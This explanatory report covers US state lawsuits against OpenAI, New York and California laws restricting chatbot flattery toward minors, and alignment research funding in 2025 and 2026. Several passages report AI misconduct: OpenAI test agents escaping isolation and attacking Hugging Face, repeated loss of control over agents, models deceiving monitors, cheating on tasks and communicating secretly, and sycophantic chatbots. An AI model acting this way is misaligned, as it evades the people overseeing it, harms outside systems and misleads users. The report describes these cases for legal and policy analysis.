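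Consumer law also avoids part of the free-speech problem that Judge Conway considered in Garcia's case. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's outputs. That defense would not affect a claim about OpenAI's own marketing, because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. The defense would matter more for the states' other main theory, public nuisance, under which they accuse OpenAI of endangering the community's health and safety.

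A deception claim is seriously limited as a way to get safer models, however, because a company can stop deceiving people by changing what it tells them. If OpenAI put a frank warning about flattery on every screen, it would weaken the states' case even if ChatGPT flattered people as much as before. To change the model itself, the states need a court order or settlement that requires more than honesty.

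### The Meta precedent

The closest model for the October suits is the states' campaign against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, although Kobach compared the suits with the states' litigation over tobacco and opioids. The press has reported two sums for the Meta campaign, $942 million and $18 billion, which come from separate proceedings.

New Mexico won the $942 million on its own. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, the company knew they were not. In August 2026 a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. That month Meta also settled litigation that 42 attorneys general began in 2023, and the $18 billion is the most it could pay under that settlement. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to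 adults*, reported that the deal ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state.

New Mexico's award comes to roughly $450 for each of its 2.1 million or so residents, and the larger settlement comes to about $55 per U.S. resident. This crude comparison suggests why a state might prefer its own case in its own court, as the eight states did in October. Those states also took on more risk, because New Mexico had to win at trial to get its award, while a settlement pays without a trial.

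Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has taken a similar position, telling the states it wants policies for "the entire AI industry" rather than one company. It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Both figures could be accurate even if a small group uses ChatGPT for hours when in distress, and those are the users the states describe.

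The cases against Meta are an imperfect precedent for those against OpenAI. They concerned products that teenagers had used for many years, and New Mexico persuaded a jury about what Meta knew about its own platforms. The states suing OpenAI still have to prove what it knew about a product that changes every few months.

### What the states want judges to order

The demands have grown more ambitious with time:

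| State | Money | Orders against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | Not reported here | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and limit the collection of minors' data |
| Arkansas, October | $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 if it hurt an older or disabled person; refunds and damages | Stop testing the most advanced models until outside monitors confirm the safeguards, and build no self-improving models until it can show they are aligned |
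| California, November | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and any profits from the misconduct | Change how it develops and tests models |
| Oregon, November | At least $2.035 billion | Strengthen safeguards |

Florida's list comes from *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group that took the case as proof that "No law has an AI exemption." The state combined consumer-protection claims with product liability and other injury claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Geo News reported that the October states also want OpenAI to give up the profits it made from young users who were harmed.

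The demand about self-improving models is the only one in these suits that refers to alignment. Reuters reported that the October states as a group want OpenAI to be required to ensure such models are "aligned with human values". The Next Web's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026) places the demand in Arkansas's 73-page complaint, along with the proposed halt to testing.

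A judge would have trouble applying it because alignment researchers have no agreed test for whether a model shares human values. Cotra's warning that a model may learn to hide bad behavior applies to any test a court might adopt. If the judge insisted on proof, the ban could last indefinitely. A judge who relied on outside monitors instead would make a ruling only as reliable as their tests, and the reported demands include no money to develop better ones.

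The order would also reach well beyond the deception the states allege. False claims about teenagers' safety would justify making OpenAI correct them, and perhaps the product, but they have little to do with whether a future model can improve itself. The states would have a better chance of connecting the two through public nuisance law. OpenAI would surely object that a county court in Arkansas should not decide what a California company may research.

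### From flattery to runaway agents

Neither the December letter nor the relief that EPIC lists from Florida's original suit includes anything like the demand about self-improving models. The situation changed in between with a series of agent incidents, in which AI systems acting through tools reached real computer systems without authorization. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

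Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In the letter, Bird complained that OpenAI had switched off safeguards against high-risk hacking without confirming that the test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In September, Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while its case continued. The October complaints covered the agents as well as the suicides. Kansas described models that deceived their users and developed secret ways to communicate, and Montana cited Altman's own warnings about human extinction.

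The timing suggests that the agents, more than the flattering chatbots, prompted the states to ask about alignment. But industry insiders were issuing public warnings in the same months, and the attorneys general may have been responding to those too.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted the company. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of developing models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. A researcher would call those alignment failures. He argues that developing such models without adequate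 safeguards is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. The state's main argument does not address the chatbots' effect on children.

OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports on the incident and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The company had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest "significantly more" in stepping in when models misbehave, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This spending would go to a problem close to alignment, and OpenAI linked it to the agents.

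The penalties alone would give OpenAI little reason to spend. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000. West Virginia puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $25 billion a year. The total would be far larger if a court counted every person who saw a misleading statement, but otherwise the orders and the surrender of profits matter much more than the penalties.

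Matthew Platkin, who helped lead the December letter as New Jersey's attorney general, has also shifted his focus from chatbot flattery to AI agents. In November 2026, now in private practice, he filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) on behalf of four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint opens with the escape of the OpenAI agents.

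## What the chatbot laws require

Attorneys general had to apply general consumer laws to chatbots, but state legislators could write new rules. New York and California did so in 2025 and again in 2026. Their 2025 laws mainly require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Their 2026 laws also regulate how a chatbot behaves toward children, and both restrict flattery.

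### Notices and crisis protocols

New York included its first companion-chatbot law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, in its May 2025 state budget. The law covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship and remember earlier conversations, according to The Indian Express. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice when a conversation starts, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

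The lawmakers behind this law were worried about minors who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and about allegations that chatbots had sympathized with children who wanted to kill their parents. The GPT-4o update is very unlikely to have prompted the law, because WSKG (2025) was already describing the finished version on May 9, 11 days after OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

California enacted SB 243 that October, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). The law requires companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. Companies must also have and publish a crisis protocol, and they originally had extra duties toward users they knew to be minors. Injured people can sue under the California law, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California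 Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

Neither law would have changed GPT-4o's answers. People who asked ChatGPT for advice already knew it was a program, so a reminder every three hours would probably do little against flattery.

The crisis protocols address a more urgent need. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Rand study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. But a protocol triggered by signs of suicidal thinking takes effect late, and would not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a teenager for the previous month that nobody else understands him.

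### California's second law

In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he did not want to ban children from using chatbots. In his veto message, reprinted in a California Legislature analysis, he promised a bill the following year that would build on SB 243. The Senate gave that bill, SB 1119, final approval by 39 votes to 0, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which also has the full text. Now known as Adam's Law, it replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors with a much longer list, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

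The law applies to companion chatbots, but its definition could include many general assistants. According to National Law Review's summary, a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer-service bots and some other specialized tools are exempt. ChatGPT probably qualifies because people confide in it and it can remember them, although OpenAI could argue that it built ChatGPT for other purposes.

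Companies can find out how old a user is, mainly through age information from the phone's operating system or app store, or they can give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that bars children is exempt from nearly all of the other duties but must explain on its website how it checks ages.

For companies that admit children, the duties can be sorted by what they would change:

| Kind of duty | What Adam's Law requires | Effect on the GPT-4o update, had the law applied |
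|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Remind children that they are talking to an AI system, publish a child-safety policy, label advertisements | None |
| Crisis response | Refer children at risk to a crisis service, act on imminent threats, keep records | None on the flattery, though it might have limited some of the harm |
| Product design | Switch off memory and notifications, limit time, offer parental controls, take reasonable measures against 14 behaviors | Direct, because one of the 14 is excessive flattery |
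| Assessment and audit | Assess and reduce risks to children before a major update, submit to outside audits, test whether families can find the safety controls | Possible, depending on what OpenAI chose to test |
| Research | Nothing | None |

The 14 behaviors include claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. The list would cover Bing's declaration of love to Kevin Roose if he had been a child.

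Some of the protections are weaker than they look. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it can choose between alerting a parent whose account is linked to the child's and giving the child a direct connection to a helpline. A family could therefore still go unalerted under this law, as the Habib family complained they were. Parents must be able to block access for children under 16, but the law does not guarantee this for older teenagers such as Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died.

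Under this law, families can sue for damages over failures in crisis response or product design that harm a child. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. A plaintiff would not need to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product, which is one of the main obstacles in the Raines' suit. The dispute over cause would remain, because the plaintiff must show that the violation caused the harm. Families cannot sue for damages over a company's failure to do its risk assessment.

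### Adam's Law and the GPT-4o update

The law's main duties start on July 1, 2027. If they had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its update was a "substantial modification", meaning a release that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. The update added a new reward signal and changed the model's personality, which sounds material. But OpenAI could have argued that a slightly different tone is not a new function, and it did not know before the launch how large the difference would be. Here the law depends on a company being able to recognize an important change before it has measured the effects.

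If the update counted, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk that children would suffer physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, a serious invasion of privacy or illegal discrimination. Flattery is not on that list, so an assessor would have had to recognize it as a possible cause of psychological harm. OpenAI might have written up its generally favorable test results and released the update.

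A company must also list the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describe any tests of its own and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. This could have helped because researchers had already published tests for sycophancy, and an honest list of relevant research would have made them harder to leave out. However, the law does not name any test or set a maximum score.

The clearest violation would have involved one of the 14 behaviors, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it when a child is using the chatbot. OpenAI would have struggled to show that its measures were reasonable because it had not tested for sycophancy before release.

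This duty protects only children, and OpenAI could have met it without fixing the model. It might have given children's accounts a system prompt against flattery and left adults with the flattering version, though fixing the model might have been simpler because both groups use the same one. A company that chose not to check ages would have had to protect adults too.

An outside audit would probably not have caught the flattery problem in time. Existing chatbots don't need a first audit until January 2029, and then need one every two years. A company needs an extra audit before a major update if its own assessment finds an increased risk to children. If OpenAI had not tested for flattery, it would have found no increase and needed no extra audit. Auditors mainly examine whether a company follows adequate policies, though they must also describe how the company tested its safeguards.

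The results will be of limited use to outside researchers, because companies must publish a high-level summary but the full report is confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. The attorneys general had asked for much fuller disclosure in their December 2025 letter.

The final law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. Industry groups had complained about overlap with SB 243 and disproportionate costs for startups, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. The exemption helps startups, but it may also cover specialist companion services whose users form the strongest attachments.

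The penalties are high enough to matter even to OpenAI. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If the April update had illegally flattered a hypothetical 100,000 children in California through a single negligent violation, the maximum penalty would have been $500 million, though a judge could award far less. A penalty on this scale would still give a company a strong reason to run a sycophancy test, which costs very little by comparison.

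### Time limits and Microsoft's turn cap

By default, a child in California will be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. Like Microsoft's cap on conversations with Bing, the limits restrict both single sessions and daily use without changing the model.

California's limit is much looser than Microsoft's. At one message a minute, an hour would allow 60 turns, four times the 15 questions after which Microsoft said Bing tended to go wrong. Microsoft's limit was meant to keep Bing's responses from getting worse, while California's is meant to keep children from spending too long with a chatbot.

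The rules on memory are an even closer parallel. Companies must switch off "persistent conversational memory", the use of old conversations in new ones, unless a parent turns it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, they may leave it on if they have effective safeguards against the chatbot's protections wearing down. The law lists "limits on multiturn conversations" as an example of these "research-backed" controls.

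That description is generous, because tests of sycophancy in long conversations have had conflicting results and trials of emotional reliance have not shown whether a daily limit helps.

The restriction on memory has better support. If the effect of user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured also holds for teenagers, switching off memory could reduce flattery in the first minute of a conversation, before a time limit takes effect.

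### New York's second law

Hochul signed Article 48 seven weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law. At the ceremony she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the final text in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). Yanes, LaCasse and the Associated Press also give January 1, but Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* says six months after the signing, which would be late April 2027. The six months may come from an earlier draft.

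New York took a blunter approach than California:

| | California's Adam's Law | New York's Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | January 1, 2027 |
| Users whose age is unknown | Protected like children | Protected like children |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Ban on "flattery or sycophancy" |
| Memory | Off by default, but parents can allow it | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions |
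| Default time limits | One hour per session, two per day | None |
| Risk assessments and audits | Required | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Prosecutors and, for some violations, families | Attorney general |

Article 48 covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT, even if people don't think of it as a companion. Customer-service and research tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. A company may accept a user's word that he is a child but not that he is an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

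The law lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature. Some, such as encouraging self-harm and claiming to have human emotions, overlap with California's list. Others go further than California's: a chatbot may not give a minor anything framed as its personal opinion, even on request. It also may not imply that it has a professional relationship with the user, so a tutoring program that calls itself "your math teacher" could break the law.

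### How to test for flattery when the law does not define it

Article 48 bans chatbot features that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with a minor, but it defines neither word. *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), a letter to Hochul from the trade group CCIA, quotes a narrower earlier version that covered outputs that put flattery ahead of "the user's safety". Without that limit, the ban can apply to a chatbot that overpraises a poem as well as one that approves a dangerous plan.

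A developer could still adapt the tests that Sharma and colleagues used. To measure flattery, it could give the chatbot the same weak short story twice, posing as a 15-year-old who says they wrote it and then as one who says they found it online. If the chatbot praises the story much more warmly the first time, the extra praise is flattery. To measure sycophancy, the developer could object to correct answers without giving a reason and record how often the chatbot changes its answer.

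The developer would then repeat these tests in long conversations and with the chatbot's memory of the same session switched on, which the law allows for up to 12 hours. Human reviewers should check a sample of the scores. A benchmark written for adults might also miss the ways teenagers ask for reassurance, so the prompts would have to resemble what teenagers write.

No realistic test can show that a chatbot never flatters anyone. If the chance of a sycophantic reply is p and a user gives the chatbot n opportunities, then, treating the replies as independent,

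P(at least one sycophantic reply) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the medical tests described earlier, only 0.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's multi-turn responses were sycophantic. At that rate, a teenager who pressed it 100 times would have about a 33% chance of getting at least one sycophantic reply. A developer that found no failures in 3,000 representative tests could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.1%. That could still mean up to a thousand sycophantic replies across a million conversations.

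So it matters whether one bad reply breaks the law. The statute covers "design features" that generate a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. An attorney general could argue that a single flattering answer is enough. A company could respond that one answer is not a design feature and that the state must show a tendency to produce such answers. The company's reading is more sensible and resembles Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas in Garcia's case. Under that reading, a developer's own test results would be important evidence for one side or the other.

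The law lets the attorney general issue rules, which could clear up much of the confusion. The rules could define the two words, recognize particular tests, and set a maximum rate. Neither California's law nor the letter from the attorneys general sets a maximum.

### Could ordinary kindness break the law?

Critics worry that the ban will catch normal conversation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a 14-year-old solves a hard equation and the chatbot replies "Great work!", a cautious lawyer might want to remove the praise even though it is deserved.

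Industry groups have raised the same objection more forcefully. CCIA argued that companies could not know in advance whether they were complying, even under the narrower draft. Tech:NYC, a New York industry group, criticized the law's "vague language", according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that some business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague. An earlier memo, The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), predicted that the bill would also cover educational and research tools that minors use every day.

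These groups have an interest in weaker rules, but their complaint about vagueness is fair for a single reply. California's wording is better because "disproportionate to the context" gives a developer something to compare the praise with. The complaint is weaker when a model shows a clear pattern. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, models sided with users in half the disputes where the users had behaved badly, which is recognizable as sycophancy without a precise definition.

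New York's missing definition could also lead companies to fix the wrong thing. Making a chatbot cold is the easiest way to look compliant, but a cold chatbot can still be sycophantic, for example by telling a teenager he was right to insult his sister. A model could also learn to contradict users who are correct, so developers would need to test for both mistakes.

Some companies may prefer to keep minors out. CCIA warned that teenagers might then turn to foreign or underground services. That is plausible, but CCIA didn't estimate how many would. It proposed protecting only children under 13, in line with the federal children's privacy law. That would simplify age checks, but it would not have covered Sewell Setzer, who was 14, or Adam Raine.

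### Grok's posts and the limits of the lists

Neither of the 2026 laws has a rule against hateful content, so they would have done little about Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. New York's definition is probably broad enough to include Grok. If a minor had asked it a question, a reply praising Hitler might have violated the ban on "personal opinions", but that ban also covers harmless opinions, such as praise for a football team. California's rule against encouraging a child to cause others severe harm might apply to the worst posts.

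The lists match the complaints in the families' lawsuits much more closely. They cover suicide, romance, secrecy, emotional dependence and chatbots that pretend to be human. Both lists also cover flattery, but only for children. Adults made up much of the audience for Bing, GPT-4o and Grok. Once a company has established that users are adults, the laws give them very little beyond the older notices and crisis protocols.

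The laws may omit hateful posts partly because a ban would regulate the ideas a chatbot expresses, and courts would probably examine it more strictly than a rule on session length. Legislators can also win votes more easily by protecting children than by deciding which political statements a chatbot may make.

### Other states and money for research

Twelve states, including California and New York, had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hawaii was the latest. Second laws in California and New York make the strictest rules considerably stricter. Gluck told the Associated Press that other states could copy either state's approach when their legislatures reconvene in 2027. Congress has done little to regulate AI.

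Neither of the 2026 laws appropriates money for research. The legislative counsel marked Adam's Law "Appropriation: NO". California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) attributed the state's costs under an earlier version of the bill to the attorney general's regulations and annual reports. Penalties under the final law can pay for more lawsuits but do not provide grants for studying sycophancy. They go to the prosecutor's office that brought the case or, if the attorney general brought it, to a state fund for law enforcement.

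Fines from companies that break New York's first law help pay for a statewide suicide-prevention network, WSKG reported. The budget that contained the law also included an investment in AI research "for public good", according to MLex's *New York governor approves state budget that includes new AI regulations*. That investment is the closest thing to a research appropriation in this legislation, but it is for general AI research rather than alignment, and its place in the same budget doesn't show that chatbots prompted it.

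In 2026, New York lawmakers also approved a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled toys for children while a task force studies how the toys affect children's development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. The task force will not study how to make the models inside the toys more reliable.

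## What the funding record shows

The chatbot laws provided no money for alignment research, but funders committed up to about US$400 million to it in 2025 and 2026, not counting AI companies' spending on their own research. Most of this came from one American philanthropic organization and the governments of Canada and Germany. Their known reasons for funding it do not include chatbot flattery, the failures of Sydney and Grok, or the death of a teenager.

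The stated reasons for funding fall into four groups: a chatbot failure, an agent incident, catastrophic risk, and nothing specific. Catastrophic risk here covers any warning about large-scale harm from future or autonomous systems. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of real ones, especially when they come from the recipient. A research group that has just won a grant will describe it in the way most likely to attract staff and more donors.

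### Programs before 2026

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a grant program for research on safe AI systems, and Britain set up an AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. Bing's chatbot, Sydney, had its public outbursts the same year, so the founding documents of these two programs are the most likely place to find a funder who cited it. One clear reference would be a counterexample to the claim that chatbot failures never led to alignment funding. Until someone searches those documents, the claim is much better supported for 2025 and 2026 than for 2023. Even a clear reference would need to be interpreted with care, because officials who have already planned a program may add a recent news story to its introduction.

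SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that the British institute later offered £5 million through its first Challenge Fund, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wanted research on the "most urgent AI risks" and mentioned misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems, and society's defenses against new threats. Of these, only oversight is clearly an alignment problem.

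In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with US$30 million from donors. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by late August, including a grant of undisclosed size from the Gates Foundation for new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to have no goals of its own and to act as a check on AI agents that do.

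LawZero is a possible counterexample because it began within seven weeks of OpenAI withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. But its stated reason for starting fits a fear of future systems much better than a reaction to that update. BetaKit quotes LawZero as citing evidence that the most advanced models were developing "deception, self-preservation, and goal misalignment". A chatbot's false flattery could be called deception, but it has little to do with self-preservation.

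On July 30, 2025, three weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, Canada announced that it would join Britain in funding alignment research. The Government of Canada (2025) presented the investment as a way to make AI safer, secure economic growth and strengthen trust in AI. The mention of trust could partly reflect the chatbot failures, which may have made people trust AI less, but governments mention trust in connection with nearly every AI program.

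### Private grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization funded largely by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made the largest private grant, to Resolution, a research group formerly called Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group will receive $108 million, and another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power. It plans to run small and medium-sized experiments and work on alignment theory, using AI models for part of the reasoning. A small part of the money will go to other alignment researchers.

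Resolution gave three reasons for acting now. First, it thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in the next few years, and that the companies building it have far more resources than outside researchers studying its dangers. Second, it thinks the best models are now good enough to help with alignment theory. Third, it pointed out that funding for AI safety is growing. The second and third reasons are opportunities that would exist even if no AI system had ever failed publicly.

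The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, which is fast enough for a funder to respond to a scandal while it is still in the news. Resolution did not mention a scandal, although it was recruiting and a recent one would have helped explain the hurry. Coefficient Giving's reasons may have been different.

On June 11, 2026, five organizations offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. The funders are Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, so the fund mixes private and public money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four areas:

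- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents gain new abilities or become unstable
- systems for establishing an agent's identity and reputation
- ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do together

The last area is close to alignment, while the third is closer to ordinary security. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that research on aligning individual models is not enough, because agents from different companies increasingly interact on the same networks. The call for proposals, reproduced in Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), cites three recent papers as its inspiration, including Google DeepMind's own paper on the dangers of very capable systems made up of many agents.

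This call matters to the comparison between chatbots and agents because it came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Researchers had described a danger, and funders paid for work on it before the public saw a dramatic example. The attack could not have prompted the fund, but it could have influenced the work, since applicants had until August 8 to submit proposals.

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, donated computing resources to LawZero in July. LawZero (2026) announced the donation on July 27 and said it would help train and test parts of Scientist AI on a large scale, but did not give its value. The Hugging Face attack also happened in July, but nothing in the donation's stated purpose connects the two.

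### Government money in 2026

On September 16, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) for LawZero. Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. At TVN24's exchange rate, these add up to slightly more than C$300 million, so the announced total is probably rounded. LawZero will use the money for researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing center in Canada.

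In its press release, LawZero (2026) cited "recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries" as evidence of the risks. This is the clearest link between an incident and a large alignment grant, although it comes from the grant's recipient. The phrase almost certainly refers to agents, since it would be an odd way to describe a chatbot flattering a user.

The ministers who provided the money gave other reasons. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, cited national values and "sovereign AI capacity", and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, cited competitiveness and good jobs. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, came closest to mentioning the incidents when he called Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". But LawZero had described its system in much the same way since 2025, so he may only have been repeating its description.

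The money also changes LawZero's position. According to BetaKit, it chose to be a nonprofit so that pressure from markets and governments would not compromise its safety work, but two governments have now promised it about six times what it had raised from donors by August 2025.

Britain announced its package on October 24, four days before the annual budget. The earlier figure of about £600 million against AI threats seems to include a large contribution from companies. The amounts in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* add up as follows:

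| Part of the British package | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money |
| AI models for biosecurity work, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | Company credits |
| Monitoring of diseases and countermeasures | £65 million | Public money |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Public money |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Public money |
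| Center for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million | Public money |
| Total | Up to £615 million | |

About a third of the total is therefore credit for using the companies' models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) also combines public money and company commitments in its figure of up to £300 million for the lab. Credits can be very useful to a scientist who needs a model, but they cost the companies less than their list price and cannot pay salaries.

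The AI Security Institute's £120 million is the only part that might count as alignment funding. The institute pays for research and tests advanced models before release. Testing is valuable, but it does not fix the problems it finds. Without a breakdown, it is impossible to know how much of the money will go to making models more reliable and how much to measuring how dangerous they are.

The government said it was concerned about "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The link between the package and security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came from the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP was describing the political climate, which is weaker evidence that the incidents prompted the funding than a minister saying so would be.

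Britain also has a longer-term strategy that would explain the money. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes a government that lags behind the United States and China in building advanced models and wants to be an "honest broker" that monitors them. In the same announcement, the government gave more money to a new institute on the economics of AI and to a fund for British AI companies, both of which can be explained without a runaway agent.

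### The grants compared

The table covers the main outside grants of 2025 and 2026. It leaves out companies' internal research and grants for mental-health studies. The amounts cover different numbers of years, and several are maximums.

| Date | Funder and recipient | Amount and type | Purpose | Reason given | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, to researchers | £5 million, public | AI security and safety | Urgent AI risks | Catastrophic risk |
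| June–August 2025 | Gates Foundation and other donors, to LawZero | Over US$35 million, private | Scientist AI | Deception and self-preservation in advanced models (LawZero's reason) | Catastrophic risk |
| July 2025 | Canada, jointly with Britain | Public investment | Alignment research | Growth, safety and trust | Nothing specific |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind and four others, to researchers | Up to US$10 million, mixed | Groups of interacting agents | Unpredictable collective behavior | Catastrophic risk |
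| July 2026 | Nvidia, to LawZero | Computing, value undisclosed | Training and testing Scientist AI | Support for the science | Nothing specific |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany, to LawZero | Up to C$300 million, public | Staff and computing | Recent incidents (LawZero's reason); sovereignty and jobs (ministers' reasons) | Agent incident, for LawZero's reason only |
| October 2026 | UK government, to AI Security Institute | £120 million, public | Testing and research | Cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats | Catastrophic risk |
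| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | US$108 million plus up to US$52 million, private | Alignment theory and experiments | Superintelligence may come soon (Resolution's reason) | Catastrophic risk |

Some of these choices are debatable, but no reasonable change would move any of the eight into the chatbot group. "Unpredictable collective behavior" could mean anything from unusual stock market activity to a disaster, so a stricter reader would put the multi-agent fund under "nothing specific". The British funding could also form its own national security group.

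The private and public funders also seem to have wanted different things. LawZero's private backers and Coefficient Giving funded groups that worry about deception and superintelligence. The ministers wanted protection from attacks, jobs at home and less dependence on foreign technology. Alignment research suited both, which may partly explain how it raised so much in one year.

None of the purely public grants in the table came from the United States, although Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI are American companies. American families also filed the best-known suits, and American legislators banned flattery. If public anger at chatbots led directly to research funding, one would expect to see that funding first in the United States.

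### American money for AI in science

The US government had money for AI research. In July 2026 the White House said federal agencies would commit more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department. The program selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

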